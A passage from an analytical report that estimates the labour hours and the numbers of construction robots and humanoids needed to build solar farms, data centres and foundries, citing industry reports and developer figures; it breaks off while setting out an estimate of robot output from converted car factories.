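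The labour for two of these steps can be estimated from crew sizes and daily rates. A conventional piling crew has six or seven workers, according to a 2024 New York Times article carried by The Star, and drives about 100 piles a day, according to pv magazine (2023). With eight-hour days, each pile takes about half an hour of labour. Culcairn, a 350-megawatt (MW) farm in Australia, had 98,000 piles in the ground, or 280 per megawatt, as its tracker neared completion, according to pv magazine Australia's *Mounting install at Culcairn Solar Farm picks up pace using Leapting robots* (2025). The 967 MW Gemini farm in the Mojave Desert has 257,000 foundations, or 266 per megawatt, according to Kenning's *Filling the workforce gap*. At 270 piles per megawatt, piling takes about 140 hours of labour per megawatt.

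*Rise of the robots* (Hava, 2026) reports that builders expect a crew of six to install 600 to 700 panels a shift, or about 13.5 per person per hour. A megawatt takes 1,667 panels of 600 watts each, so placing them by hand takes about 125 person-hours. The Chinese robot maker Leapting gives a similar manual rate of 90 to 120 panels per worker in an eight-hour day. RenewEconomy attributes the same daily figure to three or four people working together, but that would make each of them three or four times slower than a member of Hava's crew, so the per-worker figure is more plausible.

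The labour for the other steps has to be estimated from the size of the whole workforce. Culcairn had about 600 people on site at its peak. If the average over 15 months was half that, they worked 750,000 hours, or about 2,100 per megawatt. Smart Grid Observer reports that Darden, a 1,150 MW farm under construction in California, is expected to create more than 2,000 construction jobs over 1.5 to 3 years. If the average workforce there is also half the peak, the work would take 2,600 to 5,200 hours per megawatt, but that includes building a very large battery plant and a 15-mile power line.

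An estimate based on costs gives a similar number of hours per megawatt. Baltimore-DC Building Trades, a group of construction unions, says installation labour is typically 10% or less of the cost of a renewable energy project. If a farm costs $1 million per megawatt and labour costs $50 an hour, 10% pays for 2,000 hours. The estimate of 2,100 hours could still be wrong by a factor of two, because it depends on the guess about average staffing.

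| Step | Human hours per MW | What machines do now |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and grading | part of the remainder | Locate each pile by satellite; kits can automate bulldozers |
| Driving piles | about 140 | Carry, position and drive piles, and record the result |
| Racking | part of the remainder | Field factories attach panels to tubes before installation |
| Placing panels | about 125 | Lift and place panels, while people fasten them |
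| Wiring | part of the remainder | Dig the cable trenches |
| Grid connection and testing | part of the remainder | Little; people do the work |
| Remainder, with deliveries and supervision | about 1,835 | |
| Whole farm | about 2,100 | |

### Piles and trenches

Built Robotics, a San Francisco company, turns ordinary construction machines into robots by adding sensors and control equipment. Its RPD 35 pile driver is a Caterpillar excavator that carries up to 224 piles and weighs 144,000 pounds (65 tonnes) fully loaded, according to Built Robotics' *Technical Specifications* (2026). It finds each pile's position, drives the pile and records the result, while a second robot alongside it stabilises the piles.

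Built estimates that the machine drives 300 piles a day with a crew of two, which would cut piling labour from 140 hours per megawatt to about 14. The company has also publicised a rate of one pile every 73 seconds, according to Big Think's *Massive autonomous robot is 3 to 5 times faster than a human*. At that pace the machine would drive nearly 400 piles in eight hours, so the estimate of 300 allows for losing about a quarter of the day. Built's robots have worked on five projects for Blattner, a large solar builder, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025), but nobody outside the company appears to have verified either rate.

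Built has a longer record in trenching. Kenning reports that Built's trenching robots had worked on about 24 projects of 100 to 250 MW since 2018, and that the company claims they cut the cost of trenching by 10 to 30%.

Counting piles underestimates the work on difficult ground. In hard soil, a crew may have to drill a hole before driving each pile, and another crew then straightens the piles that went in badly. Ojjo, the Californian company that supplied Gemini's foundations, replaces each pile with a light steel truss and uses one machine to drill and drive in a single pass, adjusting to the soil as it goes. Ojjo claims this halves both the foundation labour and the steel, according to Wesoff's *How robots could dramatically speed up solar farm construction*.

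Companies keep releasing newer machines with little independent testing. After an operator starts the sequence by remote control, Xpanner's X1 Piling R6 positions a pile, checks that it is vertical and drives it to a programmed depth. The company says it works 45% faster than the previous model. EcoPortal's *Un robot automatiza una de las tareas más repetitivas* (2026) notes that this figure doesn't compare the machine with manual crews and that no published independent evaluation supports it.

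### Machines that place panels

Maximo has installed more panels than any other robot described here. The American power company AES developed it and later spun it off as a separate business. Each robot is about the size of a pickup truck and lifts panels into place with suction cups on a long arm. In March 2026 AES announced that a fleet of four had installed 100 MW at its Bellefield project in California, according to CleanTechnica's *More Solar Power, 2x Faster With Maximo Robots* (2026). AES had planned to reach 100 MW by the end of 2025.

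The advertised speed is more than one panel a minute. The company's chief commercial officer gives a more useful figure of 400 to 500 panels per shift in PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Oitzman's *Transforming solar farms* (2025) gives a similar figure of 1,900 panels, or 1 MW, a day for the four robots together, about 475 each. Crews working with Maximo installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, so each robot still had two or three people with it. All these figures come from AES or Maximo, and AES also owns the site.

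LUMI, a robot from the American company Luminous Robotics, reached almost the same output in a trial of 5,000 panels at the Goorambat farm in Australia. Hava reports that LUMI and two workers, one to fasten the panels and one to tighten the bolts, installed 75 panels an hour and about 450 a shift. LUMI is designed to install 130 an hour. Luminous says each person installs 3.3 times as many panels with the robot, but it also sends a technician with each one. Counting the technician, the shift average is about 19 panels per person per hour, or 1.4 times the manual rate.

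The trial lasted about a month. Installing 5,000 panels over 21 working days works out to about 240 a day, roughly half the stated shift rate. The crew lost two days rearranging pallets, and the engineers issued 27 software updates to deal with problems found on site. Luminous says the cost per watt is currently about the same as for manual work.

Leapting's robot also worked more slowly than claimed on the company's first commercial project in Australia. It placed almost 10,000 panels at Culcairn in just under ten weeks, or about 200 per working day, according to pv magazine Australia's *Leapting robot completes install of 10,000 PV modules* (2025). At the roughly 60 panels an hour that Leapting claims, the job would have taken about 21 eight-hour days. More Chinese machines are coming. TrinaTracker, part of the panel maker Trinasolar, launched a panel-installing robot called Buildex in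 September 2026, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (2026).

Terabase Energy, a company in Berkeley, California, attaches panels to tracker tubes in its Terafab, a temporary factory on the building site, instead of placing them one by one in the field. Vehicles then carry the finished sections to their rows. Terabase Energy (2026) says the second version finishes a section every two minutes. Running around the clock, one line could install more than 20 MW a week, or about 1 GW a year. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, it would install about 240 MW.

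The field record is much smaller. The first version installed about 40 MW across several projects, according to pv magazine (2026). The US Department of Energy's *Success Story—Putting Solar Energy Installation on Autopilot* confirms 10 MW at a 400 MW site in Texas in 2022, but the two-minute cycle is the company's own figure. The second version is now working on part of the 457 MW Tormes project, also in Texas, according to pv magazine's *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). Terabase had two factories available in spring 2026 and expected to have ten by the second quarter of 2027. It says its planned capacity is up to 10 GW a year, but that requires all ten to run day and night, and on one shift they would install 2.4 GW a year.

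| Machine | Reported work | Rate | Who vouches for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximo 3.0 | 100 MW at Bellefield | 400–500 panels a shift | Developer only |
| LUMI | 5,000-panel trial at Goorambat | 450 panels a shift; about 240 a working day over the trial | Developer only |
| Leapting | Almost 10,000 panels at Culcairn | 60 an hour claimed; about 200 a working day achieved | Developer only |
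| Terafab | About 40 MW with the first version | 20 MW a week if the second version runs nonstop | Developer only |
| Built RPD 35 | Built's robots used on five Blattner projects | 300 piles a day | Developer only |

### Machines for one gigawatt a year

One gigawatt of 600-watt panels is about 1.67 million panels. A machine that places 60 panels an hour and works 2,000 hours a year places 120,000 panels a year, or 72 MW. Building 1 GW a year would take about 14 such machines, and building 1,000 GW a year would take about 14,000.

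The reported output of Maximo and LUMI barely changes this estimate. A machine that sets 450 panels a shift for 250 shifts a year installs 112,500 panels, or 67.5 MW, so installing 1 GW a year takes 15 machines. Lost days affect the number of machines needed more than top speed does. At the 200 panels a day that Leapting averaged at Culcairn, a machine would install only 30 MW a year, and 1 GW a year would take 34 machines.

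The number of machines also depends on the choice of panel. At the 1,900 panels per megawatt reported for Maximo, it rises from 15 to 17 per gigawatt. Darden will have about 3.1 million panels for 1,150 MW, according to the California Energy Commission (2025), or 2,700 per megawatt. At that density, each gigawatt of rated capacity would need 24 machines. Much of the difference is probably because developers often install more panel capacity than the farm can feed into the grid.

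Driving piles takes fewer machines. One gigawatt of solar has about 270,000 piles, and a robot that drives 300 a day for 250 days a year drives 75,000, so four robots are enough to install a gigawatt's piles in a year. At half the claimed rate, eight would be needed. Each robot would also need its stabilising partner, so the number of vehicles could be twice as high.

There is no comparable field rate for racking, but the number of sections to mount can be estimated from Terabase's figures. A line that finishes a section every two minutes and installs 20 MW in a nonstop week puts about 4 kilowatts on each section, or about 250 sections per megawatt. If a machine could mount one tube section on its piles every five minutes, it would mount 24,000 a year, and 11 machines could mount the sections for 1 GW in a year. The five minutes is an assumption, and at ten minutes the work would take twice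 as many machines.

| Task | Machines for 1 GW a year at stated or assumed rates | At the slower rates |
|---|---|---|
| Driving piles | 4 | 8 |
| Mounting racking (assumed rate) | 11 | 21 |
| Placing panels | 15 | 34 |
| Total | 30 | 63 |

Building 1,000 GW of solar farms a year would take a total of 30,000 to 63,000 machines. That is equal to 5 to 10% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, though a 65-tonne pile driver takes far more steel and factory space to build than a robot arm.

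Wiring could require more than ten times as many robots as piles, racking and panels combined, even at the slower rates for those tasks. Robots dig trenches, but people still plug panels together, secure cables and connect them to electrical equipment. If this work takes a quarter of site labour, or roughly 500 hours per megawatt, building 1 GW a year needs 500,000 hours. As estimated earlier, a robot working one shift at half speed and 70% uptime does 700 human hours of work a year, so wiring would take about 700 robots.

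Redesign could shrink that number. *Utility-Scale PV*, from the US national laboratory for renewable energy (NREL), includes a cost scenario in which factories attach and wire panels in advance. In that scenario, automation, pre-assembly and designs that cope better with wind cut the cost of labour and non-panel hardware by 30%. Luminous is working with manufacturers to replace nuts and bolts with push-pins or rivets, and its Australian manager expects the change to take a couple of years to spread.

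World demand today is below 1,000 GW a year. Kenning cites an older forecast that total solar capacity would rise from 2,000 GW in early 2025 to 3,500 GW by the end of 2027, which implies additions of about 500 GW a year. Placing all of those panels would take about 7,500 machines, but fewer are needed because some of the panels go on rooftops, where these vehicles cannot work. *Inside the Solar Buildout* (ULE Group, 2026) reports that American builders installed 34.7 GW of large solar farms in 2025. Just over 500 machines could place that many panels. AES has said it hopes to deploy hundreds of robots, which is close to the number needed for all large American solar farms.

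### Humanoids in place of the crew

Suppose instead that humanoids took over the existing jobs. At 2,100 hours per megawatt, building 1 GW a year requires 2.1 million hours of work, or about 1,050 full-time people. On the same assumptions about speed and uptime, replacing them all would take about 3,000 humanoids working a single shift or 685 working around the clock. Building 1,000 GW a year would take about 3 million on a single shift or 685,000 around the clock.

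| How to build 1 GW a year | Special machines | Humanoids | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Machines for piles and panels, people for the rest | 19 | 0 | 960 |
| Machines for piles and panels, humanoids for the rest (one shift) | 19 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Humanoids for everything (one shift) | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Humanoids for everything (around the clock) | 0 | 685 | 0 |

The 19 machines save only about 9% of the labour, because they don't do most of the work of building the farm and people still have to work beside them. Placing panels by hand would occupy about 180 humanoids on one shift. With 15 Maximo-type machines, the work left for people would occupy about 100 humanoids. The special machines are therefore much better than humanoids at lifting, but most of the robots in a fully automated crew would be doing the many small jobs that remain.

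This result depends heavily on the estimate of total labour. If a farm takes 1,000 hours per megawatt, the number of humanoids falls by half and the machines save nearly a fifth of the work. The result also assumes that a humanoid could do all the site work at half human speed, including driving bulldozers, which need only a control kit. A small humanoid could not replace a worker in the lifting crew, because the panels weigh 75 to 100 pounds (34 to 45 kilograms), according to PV Tech.

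### What robots do not speed up

Faster construction shortens only part of a project. Darden's developer applied for approval in November 2023 (California Energy Commission, *CEC to Hold First Public Meeting on Darden Clean Energy Project*, 2024), and the state posted its decision in June 2025 (CEQAnet, *Darden Clean Energy Project*, 2025). Approval took 19 months under a procedure designed to be quick. If construction takes another 18 months, the two stages will last 37 months. Terabase said its first commercial project made construction 25% faster. Cutting Darden's construction time by 25% would shorten the total by four and a half months, or about 12%.

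Permits delay each farm but do not necessarily limit how many a country can finish in a year, since developers can apply for many sites at once. Grid connections can impose a firmer limit, and robots that place panels would not shorten the wait for them. Darden needs a 15-mile high-voltage line and a new switching station, and Bellefield needs a 14-mile line. Kenning describes transformers and other connection equipment as a major bottleneck. ULE Group, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that about 2,300 GW of generation and storage capacity was waiting for an American grid connection at the end of 2024. Many of those projects will never go ahead, but the queue shows that developers want to connect far more than they can.

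Land is a slower constraint. Darden covers about 9,500 acres, or 8.3 acres per megawatt. At that density, building 1,000 GW of solar farms a year would require about 33,000 square kilometres of new land each year, slightly more than the area of Belgium.

Labour is still a serious limit for builders. In a survey reported in McKinsey's *Build together*, renewable energy companies ranked shortages of construction firms and workers above access to land and permits. Robots can relieve that shortage, and software can help before they arrive. ALICE Technologies has an AI system that generates and compares construction schedules. According to Kenning, the company's own figures show that the system shortens solar projects by 17% on average.

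Panels must also arrive as fast as the machines can place them. Building 1,000 GW a year would take about twice as many panels as Kenning's forecast would require. American factories could assemble 65.5 GW of panels a year by the end of 2025, according to ULE Group, well above what the country's large farms used. But McKinsey expected those factories to keep relying on foreign suppliers for solar cells and the silicon wafers inside them.

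## Robots for building data centres and foundries

Workforce figures from two large American sites suggest that building one gigawatt of data centres takes about 12 million hours of labour on site. That is roughly six times as much as one gigawatt of solar farms takes, and the work is more varied. Robots now dig, mark out floors and drill holes on some building sites, but people still do the wiring and pipe work, which probably take most of the hours. In chip foundries, which make semiconductors to other companies' designs, machines already carry the silicon wafers around the factory, but people still build the plant and install and repair its equipment.

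### The labour in one gigawatt

Crews start with earthworks, clearing and levelling the land and digging the foundations. They then pour concrete slabs and put up the frame and walls. Electricians install transformers, switchgear, backup power and cables, while pipefitters connect the cooling equipment. Technicians bring in the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, and connect them to power, cooling and the network. Finally, engineers commission the systems by testing them all under load. On a large campus the steps overlap, because the first building can open while crews are still digging foundations for the last.

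Stargate Abilene in Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle, has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. Converge Digest reports an expected peak of 5,000 construction workers. Work began in June 2024 and was due to take slightly more than two years, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Texas Standard gives a later completion date, the end of 2026. If the workforce averages half its peak over those two and a half years, the site takes 6,250 worker-years, or about 5,200 per gigawatt. Half is a guess, but the workforce did grow slowly at first, reaching just over 1,000 builders after seven months, according to Advisor Perspectives.

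Meta broke ground on its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024, with 2 GW planned at first, according to BIC Magazine. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reports 3,700 construction workers after a year and forecasts a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. If the workforce grew steadily to that peak, it put in about 4,000 worker-years in the first 18 months. If it then shrank at the same rate, the original 2 GW would take about 8,000 worker-years, or 4,000 per gigawatt.

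Meta has since expanded the plan to 5 GW of computing capacity, but the expected peak rose only to 7,500 workers, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Labour per gigawatt did not necessarily fall, because the crews may stay longer. At 4,000 worker-years per gigawatt, the campus would need 20,000 worker-years, which would take more than five years with an average workforce of 3,750, half the new peak.

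Gizmodo quotes an estimate of 11.8 million work hours and 2,892 peak jobs for a group of new Microsoft data centres in Texas. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is 5,900 worker-years, or about two for every peak job. The estimate doesn't include the data centres' capacity in megawatts, but we can still apply the ratio to Abilene.

| Site and method | Peak workers | Capacity | Worker-years per GW |
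|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion's original plan, with the workforce falling as slowly as it rose | 5,000 | 2 GW | 4,000 |
| Abilene, half the peak for two and a half years | 5,000 | 1.2 GW | 5,200 |
| Abilene, same method with a higher reported peak | 6,400 | 1.2 GW | 6,700 |
| Abilene, using Microsoft's ratio of hours to peak jobs | 5,000 | 1.2 GW | 8,500 |

The higher peak comes from gentic.news, a less established source. Combining it with Microsoft's ratio would give almost 11,000 worker-years per gigawatt. That ratio may be too high for a single campus, since a company that builds several data centres in succession can employ the same people for longer. A central estimate of 6,000 worker-years, or 12 million hours, could be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction.

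Judging by costs, the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower. TBPN Digest describes Abilene as a $12 billion build, or $10 billion per gigawatt. At $50 an hour, the labour cost assumed earlier for solar farms, 12 million hours would cost $600 million, or 6% of the cost per gigawatt. Equipment made elsewhere takes much of the budget, but 6% still seems low for site labour.

The power supply adds more work. If solar panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a data centre that uses 1 GW around the clock needs about 4 GW of panels, plus batteries. Based on the estimate for solar farms, installing the panels alone would take about 8.4 million hours. The most conspicuous robots at Hyperion, Built Robotics' 72-ton pile drivers, are helping to build its solar supply, according to Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*.

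### Robots that dig, mark and drill

Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines that repeat one task have had the most success on building sites, though larger ones are beginning to catch up.

| Step | What robots do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | Clear land and dig rough foundations | Set the plan, dig near pipes and finished structures |
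| Structure | Mark layouts and drill anchor holes | Place reinforcement, pour concrete, bolt steel |
| Electrical work | Little beyond drilling for supports | Pull, cut and connect cables |
| Cooling | Little beyond drilling for supports | Fit, join and test pipes |
| Racks | Help to move equipment in some cases | Position racks and connect them |
| Commissioning | Patrol and take readings | Run the tests and trace faults |

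Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, adds sensors and computers to ordinary excavators. By August 2026 its machines were digging with nobody in the cab at a water treatment plant in Nevada and on two other large earthworks projects, according to *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026). A site manager sets the plan, and the excavator calls a person if it gets stuck. For now the machines do early work such as clearing, levelling and rough cuts for foundations, and Bedrock says finer digging comes next.

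The company has not shown that these excavators dig faster than people. ENR reports that an earlier supervised trial moved 65,000 cubic yards of earth, about 5% of the 1.2 million in one of the new projects. Gravis Robotics, a Swiss rival, claims a productivity gain of up to 30%, according to *Gravis Robotics Raises $200 Million and Aims to Make Construction Machinery Autonomous* (Nemitz, 2026). The bigger gain may come from longer hours. The innovation director of Sundt, the contractor in Nevada, told ENR that people doing this work repeat a similar task 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

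Layout robots drive across a bare floor and mark where walls, pipes and equipment will go. Dusty Robotics, which makes them, was the most widely piloted robot company in a 2026 survey of American contractors by the research firm BuiltWorlds. Contractor magazine reports that 79% of the firms surveyed had used robots on a building site, up from 29% a year earlier. A firm counts even if it tested one robot on one project, so the increase does not necessarily mean rapid automation. The most widely adopted supplier was Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot mainly inspects sites. Three-quarters of the contractors named accuracy as a main benefit, ahead of savings in manual effort. The reported results do not include how many hours the robots saved.

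Better figures are available for drilling robots. Before crews can bolt down racks, power equipment and pipe supports, they have to drill thousands of holes in the concrete slab, and late or misplaced holes delay the next crew. The toolmaker DeWalt and the start-up August Robotics have built a robot that takes the coordinates from construction plans, drives to each point and drills into the floor. (The toolmaker Hilti sells one that drills into ceilings.) Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) reports that the DeWalt robot drilled more than 90,000 holes in a pilot with 99.97% accuracy, which leaves about 27 holes in the wrong place or at the wrong depth. It worked up to ten times as fast as traditional methods and saved roughly 80 weeks across ten projects, an average of eight weeks each. All these figures come from the companies.

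The reported speeds are at least consistent with one another. Fast Company's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction* gives 80 seconds for a small hole, 180 seconds for a large one, and more than 10,000 holes per data centre. At those rates, 10,000 holes would take 220 to 500 robot-hours, so four robots working around the clock would finish in about two to five days. Fast Company reports that workers can take up to two months.

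Yet the robot saves hardly any labour. If people take ten times as long per hole, drilling 10,000 holes by hand takes 2,200 to 5,000 hours. Even if each of Abilene's eight buildings needed that much drilling, the total would be at most 40,000 hours, less than 0.3% of the site's estimated 14.4 million. But saving eight weeks on a project of two and a half years shortens it by about 6%. The robot is valuable because other crews are waiting for the drilling to finish, so a machine can speed up construction considerably while replacing very few workers.

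Delays on these projects are expensive. Stargate Shackelford, a second site near Abilene, has a planned capacity of 1,400 MW and a capital cost of $53 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). If capital costs 10% a year, a week's delay after the owners have spent the full $53 billion would cost them about $100 million. A builder would therefore pay for robots that save a few days, even if each one costs more than the workers it replaces.

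### Why wiring and pipes are harder

Wiring is harder to automate than drilling a flat slab at listed coordinates, because electrical cables are heavy and springy and bend differently each time. Much of the work is overhead, in spaces shared with pipefitters and other crews, and a duct may now fill a space that was open two days earlier. A robot would have to find the end of a cable, route it around any obstacles, strip it and tighten the connection to the right torque. Pipes are stiffer, but they have to line up at both ends, and a bad joint can leak onto equipment worth far more than the pipe.

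A mistake may also go unnoticed, as when a loose electrical connection passes a visual check and overheats months later. Data Center Frontier classes cabling in working data centres among the tasks that remain difficult, because it demands dexterity and good perception and a small error can cause an outage. During construction the servers are not yet running, so a mistake cannot immediately cause an outage, but a construction site is less orderly than a working data centre.

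Builders can avoid some of this difficulty by changing the design. If they order electrical rooms and pump systems as finished modules, fixed robot arms can do repetitive work in a factory, and workers have fewer connections to make on site. All3, a London start-up, goes further by designing whole buildings around what its robots can assemble. Boston 25 News' *AI is moving onto the construction site*, an article produced by the cloud company Nebius, reports that All3 expects to cut project times by up to 50% and costs by up to 30%. A residential project in Koblenz, Germany, will be an early commercial test of this approach in early 2027. All3 says people will still do part of the work.

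Assuming electrical and pipe work takes 60% of the hours, each gigawatt requires 7.2 million hours of it. Robots that took over all the earthworks, marking and drilling would not reduce those hours. Moving a third of the electrical and pipe work into factories would cut site labour by 20%, though some of that labour would still be needed in the factories.

### SoftBank's plan to build with robots

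The Japanese investment company SoftBank has the most ambitious plan to build data centres with robots. In spring 2026 the Financial Times reported that its founder, Masayoshi Son, wanted to set up a company called Roze to do this and list it in the US that year at a value of $100 billion (cited in Tom's Hardware, *SoftBank plans robotics and AI firm in the US to build data centers*). Capacity (2026) noted in May that Roze had not shipped a product or published any revenue, and that SoftBank declined to comment.

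Roze had still not gone public by October, and its purpose seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank seeks $100 billion for AI-refined projects from Middle Eastern investors* reported that Son was seeking up to $100 billion from Gulf investors for a fund that would buy and automate established companies, with Roze playing a major role. Nobody had guaranteed the money. None of these reports names a data centre that Roze has built or begun.

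SoftBank has made firmer commitments elsewhere. In August 2026 it invested $200 million in Gravis, according to The Robot Report's *Gravis Robotics raises $200M for autonomous construction* (2026). Gravis fits existing excavators and loaders with cameras and AI so that they can work alone or be controlled remotely from a tablet (Fortune, 2026). SoftBank also agreed in 2025 to buy the robotics division of ABB, a large maker of industrial arms, for $5.4 billion, and has designed a server rack without cables so that robots can install and replace servers, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank готовится отправить роботов строить дата-центры*. These investments cover the start and end of construction, but a builder would need the most robots for the wiring and pipe work in between.

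### Running a finished data centre

Operating a data centre takes few people. Louisiana Economic Development expects about 1,000 operating jobs at Hyperion, or 200 per gigawatt of computing capacity. According to TBPN Digest, Crusoe promised 357 full-time jobs at Abilene, or about 300 per gigawatt. At those rates, a data centre's staff would take 20 to 30 years to work as many hours as its builders did.

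This work also needs different robots. A working data centre has flat floors and regular aisles, which suit wheeled machines, but also equipment that must not be knocked or unplugged. Data Center Frontier considers patrols with heat cameras, leak detection and security rounds ready for near-term use. Robots can also press buttons and open doors under a person's remote control. Replacing server parts is harder, especially where racks from different makers stand side by side. Data Center Frontier expects robots to take on basic handling tasks only in two to four years.

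Installing new chips takes occasional bursts of work. Gentic.news puts Abilene's AI chip count at 450,000, which would fill 6,250 racks at 72 chips each. If each rack took 100 hours to install and connect, the whole site would take 625,000 hours, or about 310 worker-years. Replacing all the racks every five years would require about 60 full-time people on average. Robots could free these workers for other jobs, but even 100 GW of data centres would employ only 20,000 to 30,000 operating staff, far fewer than building them would require.

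### Chip foundries

The daily work of a chip foundry is already highly automated. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers between machines in sealed pods, usually 25 to a pod. A vehicle lowers its pod onto a machine's loading port, and a robot arm inside the machine takes out the wafers one by one and returns them after processing. Robots position and measure wafers to within less than a thousandth of a millimetre, according to CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*. People would contaminate the wafers and occasionally drop them, so manufacturers automated these jobs long before robots could handle unfamiliar objects.

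Better robots would therefore save little labour in moving wafers. Most of the manual work that remains is in construction, equipment installation and maintenance. A chip plant needs vibration-free floors, huge air filters and miles of very clean pipe for water, gases and chemicals. Crews must then connect each production machine to power, exhaust, vacuum pumps and many gas and liquid lines. After production starts, technicians open the machines to clean chambers, replace worn parts and realign them. These jobs resemble the electrical and pipe work in a data centre, but with tighter limits on dirt and error.

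Construction time varies greatly from place to place. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. The first phase of its Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, took a little over two years, from January 2018 to the second quarter of 2020. TSMC has long-standing contractors and suppliers nearby in Taiwan, but had to assemble and train much of its workforce in Arizona. The difference may therefore reflect experience and organisation more than the number of workers, and robots would not automatically remove it.

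More than 10,000 construction workers had helped to build TSMC's Arizona site by the end of 2022, when the company was working on two plants. Some of them stayed only a few months, so the headcount does not give the hours worked. If one large plant employs an average of 5,000 builders and installers for three years, it takes 15,000 worker-years, or 30 million hours, two and a half times as much as a gigawatt of data centres. This assumption is weaker than the estimate for data centres, and the real figure could easily be half or twice as much.

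### Metal foundries

A boom in machinery would also need many more castings, the parts that foundries make by pouring molten metal into a mould. Pump housings, engine blocks, gearbox cases and the heavy beds of machine tools are usually cast because casting is a cheap way to make thick, complicated shapes. Robots also need castings for the bodies of their arms and joints.

Robots have worked in metal foundries for decades because the work is hot, heavy and repetitive. In die casting, in which a machine forces metal into a reusable steel mould, an arm can ladle the metal, spray the mould and lift out the finished part. Other arms trim and grind castings made in large batches. People still do much of the work on small batches and odd shapes, including assembling sand moulds, grinding off excess metal and looking for cracks. They also replace the heat-resistant linings of furnaces. Better general-purpose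 robots would help most with these irregular jobs. Humanoids would be of little use in a foundry that makes millions of the same car part.

### Robots per site and per year

The same formula as before converts these hours into a number of robots. A robot that works at half human speed with 70% uptime does 700 human hours of work a year on a single shift, or 3,066 around the clock. The table gives the average number of robots that would be working at once if they replaced everyone on site.

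| Project | Human hours | Robots on a single shift | Robots around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 GW data centre, built over 2.5 years | 12 million | 6,900 | 1,600 |
| One chip plant, built over 3 years | 30 million | 14,300 | 3,300 |
| 100 GW of data centres every year | 1.2 billion a year | 1.7 million | 390,000 |
| Ten chip plants every year | 300 million a year | 430,000 | 98,000 |

One hundred gigawatts a year is far above the present pace. US data centre construction spending reached $58.1 billion in the first five months of 2026, more than four times the previous record for the same period, set in 2025, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*. At that rate, spending for the full year would be about $140 billion, enough to build 14 GW at Abilene's cost per gigawatt. Without robots, building 100 GW would take 600,000 workers, while the whole US construction industry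 needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026, according to Fortune.

Even if the robots worked nonstop, the fleet needed to build 100 GW a year would be almost ten times the number of humanoids made by mid-2026. Al Khafaji, founder of the construction robotics company Monumental, told Fortune that 10,000 robots a day would cover only a few percent of the labour shortage. If he meant 10,000 robots at work on any given day, each doing one person's job, they would fill about 3% of the gap of 349,000 workers, which fits his estimate.

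The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed, for 100 GW of data centres a year | Robots needed |
|---|---|
| None (6,000 worker-years per GW, half speed, 70% uptime, single shift) | 1.7 million |
| 4,000 worker-years per GW | 1.1 million |
| 11,000 worker-years per GW | 3.1 million |
| Human builders work 3,000 hours a year, not 2,000 | 2.6 million |
| Robots work at a quarter of human speed | 3.4 million |
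| 90% uptime | 1.3 million |
| Modules and special machines remove a third of the site hours | 1.1 million |
| Robots work around the clock | 390,000 |

The schedule has the largest effect, though builders may not be free to choose it where people share the site with robots. Speed has the second-largest effect. The table describes robots that do not yet exist, and half of human speed is an optimistic assumption because no one has demonstrated a robot that can wire a building at any useful speed.

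The schedule has less effect on how many robots factories must make each year. If a robot lasts for three years of continuous work, as Todd assumes, and wears out only through use, either fleet needs about 130,000 replacements a year. The single-shift fleet is more than four times as large, but its robots last more than four times as long. Running robots around the clock mainly reduces how many a builder has to buy before work can start.

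### Equipment that more labour would not provide

Even with unlimited robots, builders would have to wait for equipment. The expansion of Meta's Hyperion data centre requires ten new power plants with a combined capacity of about 7,500 MW, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026). Those plants need gas turbines, which only a few companies make in large sizes, and transformers to connect them to the grid. Robots could help install this equipment once it is delivered.

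Crusoe, Abilene's developer, avoided part of the wait by building its own gas plant. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that construction at the turbine site took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026. Crusoe ordered ten turbines at the start and 19 more in June 2025, nearly 1 GW in total, but did not say where all of them would go. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites will generate power from gas on site to avoid long queues for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. If many developers do the same, they will have to queue for turbines instead.

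Chip foundries depend even more on a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on wafers. A plant that robots finished a year early would stand partly empty if ASML could not deliver sooner. Faster construction would also not remove financial or political obstacles. Epoch AI expects financing and equipment purchases to be difficult at Stargate's scale, and Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres.

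## How fast robot factories could be built or converted

The fleets needed for solar farms and data centres range from hundreds of thousands of robots to several million, yet factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Robot makers could close that gap by building new factories or converting old ones. Car plants are the obvious candidates for conversion, because carmakers already build about 90 million complicated machines a year. That capacity would be enough for nearly a billion robots a year if measured by weight, or about 80 million if measured by floor space.

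### A billion robots a year from car factories

Benjamin Todd published the higher estimate in January 2025. It has two steps:

90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot × 50% ≈ 840 million robots a year

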